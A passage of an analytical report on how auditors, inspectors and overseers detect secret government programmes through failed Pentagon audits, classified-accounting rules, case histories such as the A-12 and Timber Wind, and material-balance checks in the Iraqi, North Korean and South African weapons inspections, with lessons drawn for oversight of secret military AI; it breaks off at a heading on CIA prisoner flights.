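The Pentagon has had a full audit of its accounts every year since 2018 and has never passed. It is the only one of the 24 large agencies covered by the same law that has never passed an audit.

An auditor checks a sample of transactions rather than all of them. She asks for the complete list, checks that it adds up to the published total, picks a sample, and asks for the receipt or contract behind each item. She may also inspect equipment in person. If the evidence supports the accounts, she gives a clean opinion, and if it supports them apart from a specific problem, she gives a qualified one. A *disclaimer of opinion* means that the evidence was too poor to judge the accounts.

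The Pentagon often fails to keep the complete lists that an audit starts from. In 2025 its inspector general reported that the department had not kept a full record of its transactions, so auditors could not test the dollar amounts it reported.

Separate auditors examine the department's parts, such as the Army's general fund, and the inspector general has given the opinion on the whole. Khan reports these results:

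| | 2018 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts audited separately | 24 | 28 |
| Clean opinions | 6 | 11 |
| Disclaimers | 16 | 11 |
| Serious weaknesses across the department | 20 | 26 |

The even split in 2025 makes the department's audit results look better than they were. The 11 parts that received disclaimers hold at least 64 per cent of the department's budgetary resources and include the general funds of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Unlike those three services, the Marine Corps has passed an audit.

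The Pentagon failed its ninth consecutive audit in November 2026. *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances* (Stone, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes an official as saying that a majority of the department's units had passed for the first time. Published counts of how many have passed differ, at 12 and 14. Neither is a majority of the 28 parts audited in 2025, so either the number of parts has fallen or the official was counting something else. The claim of a majority should be treated with some caution until someone checks it against the inspector general's own table of audit opinions.

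### The missing F-35 parts

The clearest failure in the 2025 accounts concerned the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's largest ever acquisition programme. The countries that fly the F-35 share a pool of spare parts, many of them held by contractors. The Pentagon left this pool out of its financial statements and could not give auditors reliable data on which parts existed or what they were worth.

According to Khan, the inspector general had already found that the department did not properly account for the programme's inventory in 2023.

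The F-35 is the Pentagon's most public programme. Congress debates it every year, and allied governments publish what they pay for it. Yet F-35 parts were missing from the accounts because so many organisations handled them and the Pentagon had no reliable record of its own. A gap elsewhere in the accounts is therefore weak evidence that somebody is concealing a programme.

Between 2019 and 2023, parts of the Pentagon also reported that auditing had turned up more than $16 billion of assets and inventory that they had not been tracking.

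### Checking the balances before fixing the controls

The law requires the Pentagon to get a clean audit opinion by the end of 2028, and in early 2026 it changed its approach to get one. It had been trying to repair its controls, the routine checks that keep records accurate from day to day. It will now concentrate on proving the largest balances by testing big samples by hand and using AI to match transactions with documents.

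Suppose a depot's books show $10 billion of parts on 30 September. The Pentagon can support that figure with a system that reliably records each part as it arrives and leaves, which auditors can test and then trust, or it can send people to count the parts. If the count comes to $10 billion, the balance is right on that day and the auditor may be satisfied. But if the recording system is still broken, the books will start to become inaccurate on 1 October, and the Pentagon will have to count everything again the next year.

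Khan warns that the Pentagon would be delaying repairs to key controls by two years or more. He says pressure to meet the deadline might also tempt people to cut corners, while a fast-growing budget already makes fraud more likely.

The Marine Corps has shown that the approach can work, though it took a lot of effort. It earned its first clean audit opinion for 2023 largely through manual checking, with more than 70 site visits and tests covering about 26 million assets, and it has passed each year since. The Marines are a small part of the department, so doing the same for the Army would be a much bigger job.

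Under the plan, the Pentagon also intends to issue far fewer separate financial statements from 2027. The Army's working capital fund, for example, will no longer have its own. Outsiders will then have fewer small totals to compare from year to year, and unusual changes are easiest to see in small totals.

### Accounts that may differ from the truth

Since 2018 a US accounting rule has let federal agencies change their published accounts to protect secrets. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which sets the government's accounting rules, issued it as Statement 56, *Classified Activities*.

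The statement's basic provision lets a reporting body change what its published accounts show as long as the bottom line stays the same. If the Navy spent $60 million on the submarine software, it could report the money under another heading, and its total costs would still be right. The statement also lets one reporting body leave out a component and another include it, which can change the totals of both. Finally, it lets the board issue interpretations that permit other changes, including ones that alter the bottom line.

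Every federal agency has to print a notice that the standards allow such changes. The notice is the same whether or not the agency has made any, so a reader of the Navy's accounts can't tell whether the figures have been changed.

The defence of Statement 56 is that accurate accounts can reveal secrets. For example, a foreign analyst who saw the Navy's spending on undersea sensors rise by $60 million in a year might guess the reason. Before 2018, an agency with this problem had to choose between following the accounting rules and protecting the information. Statement 56 gave it a lawful way to do both. The real figures still exist, and auditors with the right clearances can test them.

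Critics, including the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood and the journalist Matt Taibbi, object to the damage the rule does to public accounts in general. It extends beyond the Pentagon and spy agencies, and outsiders can't tell how often an agency uses it. Readers can't distinguish a changed figure from an unchanged one, though they could at least see where a line had been blacked out.

The critics have the stronger argument about the notice. An agency could say that it had changed its accounts without saying where, which would reveal very little for a body as large as the Navy. Researchers would also know which accounts they could accept as published. The defenders are right that some figures need protecting, and it would be unfair to treat the rule as proof that agencies are hiding wrongdoing.

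### What a failed audit is evidence of

Unsupported adjustments in government accounts can total far more than the money that was ever there, because an adjustment is a correction in the books and accountants can move the same dollar through several of them. Mark Skidmore, an economist at Michigan State University, and his colleagues added up about $21 trillion of these adjustments in the accounts of the defence and housing departments between 1998 and 2015. Many people took this for missing money, and it became the best-known example of the common view that the Pentagon's failed audits are a sign of enormous hidden programmes. David Norquist, then the Pentagon's comptroller, pointed out that Congress had not given it $21 trillion in its whole history.

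The Pentagon would very probably have failed all nine audits even if it had no secret AI programmes, because old computer systems, incomplete lists and lost spare parts are enough to explain the failures. The failures show that its records are weak, but they hardly change the odds that it is hiding a programme.

Passing an audit wouldn't prove that nothing was hidden, either. The submarine software could have a receipt for every dollar and satisfy an auditor with security clearance, while the published accounts listed its cost under another heading. Weak records do make hiding easier, because an unexplained $60 million attracts no attention in a fund where auditors can't explain billions, but would be much harder to overlook in the accounts of a small agency that normally passes its audit.

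## Secret programmes disclosed later and the records they left

Unlike a failed audit, a few official inquiries show how secrecy affects the people who are supposed to supervise a programme. Investigators with clearances later compared what insiders had known with what they had told their overseers. In several of these cases, the government had acknowledged the programme or agency but hidden something else about it, so they are looser analogies for an unacknowledged AI programme.

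### The Navy's A-12 bomber

The Navy planned the A-12 Avenger II as a stealth bomber for its aircraft carriers, and ran it as a special access programme (SAP) from the start in 1984. In January 1988 it gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a development contract with a ceiling price of $4.777 billion, and the companies had to pay any costs above that. The first flight was due in June 1990.

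The A-12 contractors sent the Navy monthly cost reports, and copies went to the Secretary of Defense's staff each quarter, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). Special access rules kept those copies from the Pentagon office that routinely checked the costs of large contracts, according to *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026). Abba was a senior analyst in that office.

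The office gained access to the A-12 reports only because the Cold War was ending. In December 1989 the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, ordered a review of four major aircraft programmes, and the office's head, Gary Christle, was able to see the reports on 26 March 1990. He compared them with the figures for earlier aircraft at the same stage of development and concluded within two days that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling and at least a year late. The Navy and the contractors were still forecasting that it would stay under the ceiling.

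Cheney heard a less alarming account. On 28 March, Christle's superior told him that costs might go "a few hundred million over ceiling", and on 5 April mentioned the full $1 billion. On 17 April John Betti, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, sent Cheney a memo that gave the contractors' views but left out his own staff's estimate. On 26 April, Cheney announced that the programme would continue and identified nothing that would stop the companies from finishing under the existing contract. The Navy ordered six aircraft for $1.198 billion on 31 May. The next day the companies admitted that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

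Christle had been about right. That December the contractors asked for $1.4 billion on top of the original target price of $4.379 billion, which would have raised the price to almost exactly $1 billion above the old ceiling. The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, before any A-12 had flown. According to GAO (1991), it had spent almost $2.7 billion on development.

### Whether secrecy hid the overrun

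Access limits delayed Christle's warning. The contract had been running for 26 months when he first saw the reports, which took him only two days to understand. The limits also made him easier to dismiss, because they had kept him from learning about the programme earlier. Betti told investigators that he saw Christle as a "new kid on the block" where the A-12 was concerned.

Another group of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics' plant in January 1990 and had to hand their notes to the contractor for a security review. One set disappeared, and the contractor decided that it had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General questioned any procedure that gave a contractor control over the work of the people checking it.

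But many people with access also failed to act. In 1989 the Pentagon comptroller's staff drafted a budget decision that forecast a year's delay and a $500 million overrun. The inspector general's report dates the draft to August in one passage and October in another. It went no further after Betti and the Secretary of the Navy disagreed with it. According to Abba, analysts also saw and reported the trend, but an admiral suppressed the bad figures to avoid distracting a senior official from approving the next stage. Government auditors later found $227 million in overpayments to the contractors, which officials stationed at the plants should have caught.

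A Navy inquiry concluded that the existing controls would have been enough if people had operated them properly. 19FortyFive, a defence website, gives secrecy a larger role, saying that officials abandoned standard reporting and passed information on verbally. That claim is hard to reconcile with the monthly reports. Most likely, secrecy delayed and weakened one good warning, while people set the others aside out of ordinary ambition and deference.

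One admiral had to retire, the Navy reassigned another along with the programme manager, and Betti resigned. The contractors argued in court that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth. According to SCOTUSblog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 in 2011 that courts may not try the claims or award either side relief when a case would expose state secrets. Twenty years after the failure, secrecy therefore also limited what a court could establish about it.

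### Timber Wind

Timber Wind, the nuclear rocket project, is a closer match because its existence was secret. It belonged to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran US missile defence research and wanted a rocket fast enough to intercept missiles. The organisation budgeted about $139 million for it between 1987 and 1991. Only 100 people had access, and one of them leaked details to Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in September 1991.

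The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992) examined the three reasons that the organisation's director had given for special access in 1987:

- He wanted to hide the link between the reactor and missile defence. But intercepting missiles was the organisation's public mission, and studies of the technology had been openly available since 1956.
- He feared that the Soviet Union would copy or counter the rocket, although engineers had been discussing nuclear rockets in public since 1960.
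- He wanted a technological lead and expected a working system within three to five years. Experts thought the technology needed 17.

The auditors also learned of a reason for secrecy that was not in the request: some officials had worried that the Soviets would see the rocket as a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The auditors did not accuse the programme of breaking the treaty, but they rejected this reason because the presidential order on classification forbade classifying information to hide violations of the law. Pentagon officials disputed the findings and insisted that managers had closely examined the case for secrecy. When the auditors asked for documents showing this, officials said none existed.

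The secrecy limited debate about whether the rocket was feasible and safe. In January 1991 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, recommended removing the special access rules to allow that debate.

The Air Force took over the work in October 1991 and announced it in January 1992 under a new name, Space Nuclear Thermal Propulsion, without mentioning Timber Wind. Readers of the announcement would have thought the project was new. The auditors concluded that the Pentagon was still hiding the connection to avoid embarrassment over the leak, a reason for secrecy that the presidential order also forbade.

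Congress knew about the programme, contrary to Aftergood's suspicion that the Pentagon had concealed it from them. Three committee staff members had clearance, and committees held hearings on the programme every year from 1988 to 1991. The auditors also found no illegal or improper tests. The people missing from the discussion were mostly outside scientists.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Rocket Redux* quotes the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill report for 1992, in which the committee complained that the Pentagon used "umbrella" programmes to hide the true number of special access programmes (SAPs). The committee also said that the Pentagon had refused access necessary for oversight.

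### The spy agency's headquarters

The government acknowledged the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in 1992 but still hid the headquarters that the agency was building near Dulles airport outside Washington. The complex had four towers and about a million square feet of floor space. The only sign at the gate read "Rockwell", the name of a defence contractor, according to The Virginian-Pilot. President Clinton declassified the project in August 1994, after an audit by the Senate Intelligence Committee.

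The committee's audit team found a budget of $347 million. In the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994), Senator Dennis DeConcini described an amendment to cap spending at $310 million and withhold $50 million of the NRO's funds until the government finished reviewing the project.

Members of the House Intelligence Committee disagreed, maintaining that the NRO had kept Congress informed. Larry Combest called the charges of deception "absolutely erroneous" (Los Angeles Times, *House Panel Defends Spy Satellite Agency*, 1994). Both committees may have been partly right, because an agency can mention a building in several budget papers without ever stating its full cost in one place. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on NRO Headquarters Project* (1994) reprints the NRO's budget submissions on the building, so historians can check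 how easy the total was to find.

The Los Angeles Times' *White House Kept in Dark on $310-Million Spy Office* reports that officials acknowledged the CIA and the Pentagon had concealed the project's cost and size from the White House too. Leon Panetta, who had run the White House budget office, did not know that the office towers belonged to the government.

Questions about the building led Senate staff to a pool of unspent NRO money, which one aide called a "pot of gold". The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that staff believed this money had paid for part of the complex. Other press reports that September put the total at between $1 billion and $1.7 billion. The NRO's director and deputy director lost their jobs in February 1996.

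A satellite agency can have money left over for ordinary reasons, because satellites take years to build and launches get delayed. Suppose Congress votes $500 million a year for a satellite and the agency spends $450 million of it each year. After four years the agency holds $200 million, even if officials made every request honestly. Overseers who see only the new request will miss the surplus, so they also need to see the balance carried over from earlier years.

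### False explanations

An omission leaves a gap that someone may notice. A false explanation fills the gap with something that looks like an answer, and later researchers may rely on it. The CIA's own history of its role in UFO investigations, Haines (1997), in *A Die-hard Issue*, covers the best-known example. People who saw secret spy planes, the U-2 and the later OXCART, often reported them as UFOs. (The OXCART aircraft was also called the A-12, but has nothing to do with the Navy's bomber.)

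The Air Force attributed some of these sightings to ice crystals or temperature inversions, according to Deseret News' *Government lied to public about UFO sightings, CIA admits*. Haines wrote that spy flights accounted for over half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. The figure comes from later estimates by CIA officials who had worked on the aircraft, so it should be treated as a rough recollection.

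The official statistics also became harder to interpret. The share of sightings that the Air Force listed as unexplained fell to 5.9 per cent in 1955 and 4 per cent in 1956. If investigators counted a cover story as an explanation, the decline could be due to either better investigation or more effective deception.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a similar case from the 1980s. An Air Force colonel had given faked photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, the secret test site in Nevada, to distract attention from the stealth fighter there. The retired officer admitted this to Pentagon investigators in 2023, according to the paper. The Pentagon was by then investigating rumours it had helped to start, but its 2024 history of UFO investigations left the story out.

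Haines thought the earlier deception was perhaps justified, though it contributed to later conspiracy theories. Protecting a spy plane is a better reason to deceive the public than avoiding embarrassment. Deception does more damage when officials falsify the government's own records, as they did with the secret bombing of Cambodia, because even investigators with security clearances may believe the false entries.

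### The Afghan resettlement scheme

The British resettlement scheme mentioned earlier was kept secret for a more sympathetic reason, because people named in the leaked data risked reprisals from the Taliban. The data leaked in February 2022. In April 2024, while a court order still kept the leak secret, the Ministry of Defence opened the Afghanistan Response Route for those who did not qualify for other schemes.

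The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, published *The Afghanistan Response Route* in September 2025, two months after the government admitted the resettlement scheme existed. The report gives the Ministry of Defence's estimate of around £850 million to resettle 7,355 people. The auditor's *MoD does not know exact cost to date of Afghan data breach* explains that the ministry could not work out what it had already spent because its accounts did not separate the scheme's costs from others. The ministry also had not given the auditors enough evidence to trust the £850 million estimate. That estimate excluded compensation and all legal costs beyond £2.5 million, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD data breach could see 27,278 Afghans resettled in UK*.

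According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026), the ministry had cut the number of eligible people to 4,926 by March 2026. The fall came mostly from finding people eligible for the government's main Afghan relocation scheme instead, so much of the cost has presumably moved to that scheme rather than been saved.

The Public Accounts Committee's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) criticised the ministry for improperly withholding information from Parliament and the auditors. Secrecy protected people in Afghanistan, but the ministry could have used a private cost code without revealing anything to the Taliban. Officials may have avoided one so that fewer clerks would notice the scheme, or nobody may have thought to set one up, but the accounts would be equally bad in either case.

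### The F-117, a success

The F-117 stealth aircraft is the usual example of secrecy working well. Lockheed first flew it 31 months after the go-ahead and built 59 aircraft. After the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 in November 1988, officers credited much of its success to lighter oversight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* reports this view but adds that the programme had financial, performance and schedule problems, which became known later.

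The magazine gives a price of $42.6 million per aircraft. The Pentagon's figures, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Tab* (1990), are $6.26 billion in total and $106.2 million per aircraft. Both per-aircraft prices can be correct, because the lower one is a "flyaway" cost, which leaves out development and support. The Pentagon released the larger figure in April 1990 to win support for black programmes.

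Some congressional leaders knew about the F-117, but it is unclear how much they heard about its problems at the time. Section 119, which requires annual reports, became law about four years after the aircraft entered service. A good engineering team can succeed even if its overseers know very little, so the quality of the aircraft doesn't show how much those leaders heard.

The F-117 had a better claim to secrecy than Timber Wind. According to War on the Rocks, a 1972 Pentagon regulation generally allowed research to be classified only if it was a major breakthrough unknown to other countries, and stealth qualified. Lockheed had also reduced the technical risk by flying smaller prototypes first, which an open programme could have done too.

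### Separating secrecy from bad management

The A-12 and the F-117 were both secret stealth aircraft, but the A-12 failed and the F-117 flew in combat, so secrecy alone can't explain either result. Open programmes overrun too. The C-17 transport aircraft, which was in the same 1990 review as the A-12, went well over its contract's ceiling price.

In *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986), GAO compared how Lockheed handled documents in its regular classified work and in a special access programme. The regular system was well managed, and the government inspected its security twice a year. The special access programme's system was not well managed, and Lockheed could not account for some of its documents, nearly all of them classified. GAO did not name the programme, though Lockheed was building the F-117 at the time.

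Lockheed managed both systems, so general incompetence doesn't explain the difference well. GAO's *Information Security* describes a special access contract where the Pentagon had a security officer on site, but the officer was overloaded and inexperienced. GAO thought regular outside inspections might have prevented the loss of control. This is decent evidence that special access can make records worse, although it concerns only one contractor's paperwork.

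### What carries over to AI

Christle's method would work for AI if reviewers had results from earlier systems for comparison. He could interpret the A-12 reports quickly because he had figures from earlier aircraft. If a contractor reported that the submarine-finding software detected 95 per cent of submarines in recorded data, a reviewer who knew that five similar systems had done much worse at sea would ask for a sea trial. If test results stayed inside each SAP, she would have no reason to doubt the 95 per cent.

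The lesson of Timber Wind applies almost unchanged to AI. Officials who want special access protection for an AI system should have to explain in writing why ordinary classification would not be enough, especially when the technique is already public.

Other lessons from these programmes do not apply to the submarine software, because aircraft and buildings are hard to hide completely. Stealth aircraft needed a remote test range, and Richelson (2013) published more than 60 declassified documents on Area 51, many of them about stealth aircraft. When an F-117 crashed in a California forest in July 1986, the Air Force had to seal off the site, and reporters asked what had crashed. The submarine software could run on computers already aboard a ship, so outsiders would have nothing to photograph and no wreckage to find.

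The A-12's contractors also could not hide their failure to deliver, because they had promised a flight in June 1990 and had no aeroplane to fly. A contractor building submarine-detection software, however, can deliver a program on the agreed day that starts up and displays a map but finds very few submarines. Only someone with access to realistic tests would know that it had failed.

Cover stories could be harder to expose as well. If an AI system picks the wrong target and the ministry blames "operator error" to hide the system's existence, there may be no physical evidence to contradict the ministry. The false explanation could then enter a database of AI failures like the one in the Senate's draft for 2027, and the next team to use the model would think it safer than it is. A truthful classified entry would reduce this risk if the next team could read it.

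The data centre that trains a large model is a partial exception, since it is at least as conspicuous as the NRO's four towers. But investigators could not tell from the building how well the model worked. The A-12 investigators could still read the monthly cost reports after the programme had gone wrong. If officials delete a secret AI system's old versions and test logs when they close the programme, later investigators may have little evidence beyond what those officials choose to tell them.

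## Fuel, materials and invoices that did not add up

Officials who close a secret programme can delete its test logs, but they can rarely delete its suppliers' records. Companies that deliver fuel for hidden flights or chemicals to hidden laboratories record the quantities and bill for them. A supplier may therefore hold an invoice that contradicts the official story without knowing what the customer was doing.

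Inspectors, lawyers and journalists have used invoices and records of fuel and materials to help expose a weapons programme and secret prisoner flights. Such evidence has also misled governments, and some gaps still have no agreed explanation after decades. None of these cases involves AI.

### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors have the most developed way of checking whether resources add up, because they need to know whether anyone has taken uranium or plutonium for a bomb. They draw an imaginary boundary around a plant, measure the stock on two dates, and compare the change with the deliveries and removals in between. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, gives the formula:

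material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 70 kg left. If the stocktakers find 67 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. A thief may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or somebody may have misread a scale.

In a store of sealed, countable items, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be exactly zero. Plants that handle powders and liquids almost never get zero, because every measurement is slightly off. The IAEA therefore publishes the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of an error, that it expects for each type of plant. It is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 per cent for a separate waste store.

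At a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, a typical error of 1 per cent is 8 kg, about the amount the agency assumes a country needs for its first bomb. That much could be missing while the balance stayed within the expected error.

Inspectors can also compare two parties' records of the same delivery. If the sender records 100 kg and the receiver weighs 95 kg, someone has to explain the other 5 kg. This comparison is useful well beyond nuclear plants, because a supplier's invoice can be checked against a customer's stock book in the same way.

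### An air unit that used too much fuel

An invented example shows how the method might reveal secret flights. A military air unit logs 6,000 flying hours in a year, and its aircraft burn 3 tonnes of fuel an hour, so the logged flights should have used 18,000 tonnes. An auditor draws up the balance:

| | Tonnes of fuel |
| --- | --- |
| In the tanks on 1 January | 2,000 |
| Delivered during the year | 18,400 |
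| Needed for the logged flights | 18,000 |
| In the tanks on 31 December | 1,500 |
| Unaccounted for | 900 |

The depot issued 18,900 tonnes of fuel, 900 tonnes more than the use recorded in the logs. The difference is enough for 300 hours of unlogged flying.

The auditor estimates the standard deviation of the whole calculation at 270 tonnes, allowing for imperfect fuel meters and normal variation in how much the aircraft burn. The surplus of 900 tonnes is about 3.3 standard deviations. Random error alone would produce a surplus that large about once in 2,300 times.

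The 1 in 2,300 figure covers only the errors that the auditor included in her estimate, so it doesn't show that the unit is almost certainly hiding flights. The whole gap could be a 900-tonne delivery that a clerk entered twice. If the aircraft carried heavier loads than usual and burned 3.15 tonnes an hour, the logged flights would account for all 18,900 tonnes. The calculation makes random error an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't distinguish secret flights from bad bookkeeping.

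### How many of the suspicious units are hiding something

To judge whether a fuel gap comes from hidden flights or poor records, the auditor needs the base rate, meaning the share of all the units she might check that are hiding activity. Suppose that 1 unit in 200 is hiding flights, that 90 per cent of those units show a fuel gap this large, and that 5 per cent of honest units show the same gap because of poor records. Such errors by honest units are plausible, since the Pentagon left the F-35's pool of spare parts out of its accounts without trying to hide the aircraft.

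Out of 2,000 units, 10 are hiding flights and 9 of those show the gap. But about 100 of the 1,990 honest units (5 per cent) also show it. The auditor therefore has about 109 suspicious units, and the chance that any one of them is hiding flights is about 9 in 109, or 8 per cent.

That is still about 16 times the chance before she saw the fuel records, so she should investigate further. She might next check the engine maintenance records, which a different organisation keeps. Suppose they show more running hours than the flight logs in 80 per cent of units with hidden flights, but in only 2 per cent of honest units.

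| | Hiding flights | Honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 10 | 1,990 |
| With a fuel gap | 9 | about 100 |
| With a fuel gap and extra engine hours | about 7 | about 2 |

The chance that a unit is hiding flights rises to about 78 per cent if it fails both checks, and falls to about 2 per cent if its engine hours agree with the logs.

This only works if errors in the two records are independent. If the same careless clerk types up both the fuel and the engine records, a mistake in one will often come with a mistake in the other. Suppose half of the honest units with a fuel gap also show extra engine hours. Then about 50 honest units fail both checks alongside the 7 that hid flights, and the chance that a unit failing both has hidden flights is only about 13 per cent.

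### Iraq's growth media

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, and set up a Special Commission to check that it had. Iraq claimed that its biological work had consisted of ten people doing basic research, but UN inspectors found a gap that ordinary bookkeeping could hardly explain.

The Commission looked into Iraq's purchases of growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. In April, the United Nations (1995) reported that an Iraqi state import office had bought nearly 39 tonnes in 1988. Iraq said that hospitals needed the media to diagnose illnesses. But by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year in total. At that rate, the purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years.

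The packaging was also wrong for hospitals. Growth media spoil quickly once opened, so hospitals normally get packs of up to 1 kg. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg, and had not bought the types its hospitals used most. The types it did buy were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Normal hospital use could explain less than 1.5 tonnes of that. Iraq claimed that it had sent the rest to regional hospitals, and that rioters there had destroyed the media and the paperwork after the war. It had earlier produced documents for some of the deliveries, but then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

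The inspectors did not immediately see the importance of the media. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, records that the internal report of one 1994 inspection angered some inspectors by concluding that the Commission already knew all there was to know. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, the Commission reviewed the evidence again that autumn and tried to draw up a material balance for the equipment and media.

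In December 1994 the Commission asked several governments what they knew about sales to Iraq. Intelligence experts, in an account relayed by the news agency JTA, said Israel supplied copies of documents on 10 tons of media from Oxoid, a British company. Iraq had no control over what a British supplier kept in its files, so these documents were the kind of second record the auditor in the fuel example needed.

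Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, but denied putting any of the agents into weapons. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that Iraq submitted a new declaration in August, and that inspectors strongly suspected it had adjusted its figures for production and media use to match the missing 17 tonnes. A suspect that knows the size of a gap can invent an explanation that fits it, so accounts that balance only after a challenge are weaker evidence than accounts that balanced beforehand.

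Iraq made the fuller admission after General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, left for Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later it disclosed that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The growth media had been good evidence that Iraq was producing bacteria on a large scale, but could not have shown whether Iraq had put them in warheads.

### The same method goes wrong

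Iraq also falsified a balance in the opposite direction, by overstating how many missiles it had destroyed. In 1992 it declared 89 destroyed, but the real number was 83. Iraq had added six to hide that it was making its own missile engines. Anyone can conceal missing items this way, because false entries under "removals" account for them and the balance still adds up.

Other false entries caused errors in accounts that had seemed sound. Iraq had earlier declared as chemical weapons some of the bombs and warheads it now said it had filled with biological agents, so inspectors had to abandon their existing balance for chemical munitions. They also found records of at least $100 million in undeclared purchases for Iraq's main chemical weapons site.

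The biggest problem was that Iraq had destroyed many weapons and materials in 1991 without inspectors present, which made the quantities very hard to verify. According to the United Nations (1996), inspectors still could not account for relatively small but highly significant amounts.

Before the 2003 invasion, the American and British governments cited these unresolved amounts as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. The US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

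The growth media had been much better evidence than the gaps that remained in 2003. In 1995 inspectors could check Iraq's account against the seller's record of the purchase, and the account made no sense. By 2003 much of the remaining gap depended on what Iraq had destroyed, and Iraq was known to have kept poor records of the destruction. Those gaps would have existed whether or not Iraq still had weapons, so they should have changed people's minds much less than they did.

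### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's case began with laboratory results that didn't fit its declaration. In May 1992 it gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material. It said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors the plutonium and the waste.

A laboratory can check a claim like this by dating the plutonium. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when somebody last purified the plutonium. The waste should also match the product if both came from the same fuel.

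By July 1992 inspectors had found that North Korea's plutonium, its waste and the declared history of its fuel were inconsistent with one another, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared. Nobody could say whether the amount was "grams or kilograms", which could mean anything from a laboratory sample to enough for a bomb.

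The IAEA was careful not to treat every inconsistency as proof of cheating. In a statement from the period, it noted that countries often make mistakes in their reports and usually clear them up when inspectors ask. North Korea cleared up some minor problems, but not the main ones.

In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two sites that it thought held nuclear waste, where samples might settle the question. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites with no nuclear role, and objected that the agency had used information from a third party. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement, mainly for denying inspectors access, so the board did not have to decide how much plutonium was missing.

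Inspectors had another chance in 1994, when North Korea was about to replace the fuel in its small reactor. They could have set aside selected fuel rods and measured them later to work out how long the fuel had been in the reactor and whether an earlier load had gone missing. North Korea removed the fuel without letting them do so. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes the damage as irreversible.

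A decade later, the IAEA still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration, according to its *Report by the Director General*. In a September 2022 report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the agency said it had not been able to visit the country's main nuclear site since April 2009. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons since the declaration, but those tests don't show how much plutonium it had hidden in 1992.

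### South Africa's complete list

South Africa's records passed inspection while the government was still hiding the history of its nuclear weapons. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. A team then tried to determine whether the list was complete.

The team calculated how much uranium-235, the kind that can fuel a bomb, had gone into South Africa's two enrichment plants and how much had come out. The amounts did not match at either plant. The likely cause was careless measurement of the depleted uranium left over, which the plants had tracked less closely than their enriched uranium because it was worth little. Depleted uranium still contains some uranium-235, so a small error over a very large quantity can create a sizeable gap.

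The team also checked the enrichment plants' operating records, including electricity use at the older plant since 1980. Enrichment takes a lot of power, so undeclared production should have shown up as unexplained electricity use. The records agreed with one another and with the declared production. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) found no evidence that the list was incomplete.

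On 24 March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. By then the government had destroyed most of the programme's secret documents. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), workers had removed all the highly enriched uranium from the weapons, melted it down and returned it to the civilian nuclear authority by 6 September 1991, ten days before the inspection agreement took effect.

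The 1992 finding about the uranium therefore remained valid. The list included the material that had been in the bombs but didn't show what South Africa had used it for, and the country had no duty to disclose its past weapons work. The inspectors had visited an air force site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests in the 1970s. Officials there showed them a building and described it as a store and workshop.

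After the announcement, inspectors asked for and received more records. They examined many thousands of documents, and the gap at the older plant shrank substantially, enough that they thought it reasonable to call the balance consistent. They gave lower priority to the newer plant, which made uranium for power stations, and its gap was still unresolved in September 1993. There were also no records of how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme had received. South African officials explained that they had treated it as ordinary metal.

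The inspectors could not have done this if South Africa had thrown away its old records, which the rules required it to keep for only five years. South Africa had also decided to give up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe that it had. A government still running a secret programme has little reason to hand over fifteen years of operating records.

### The CIA's prisoner flights

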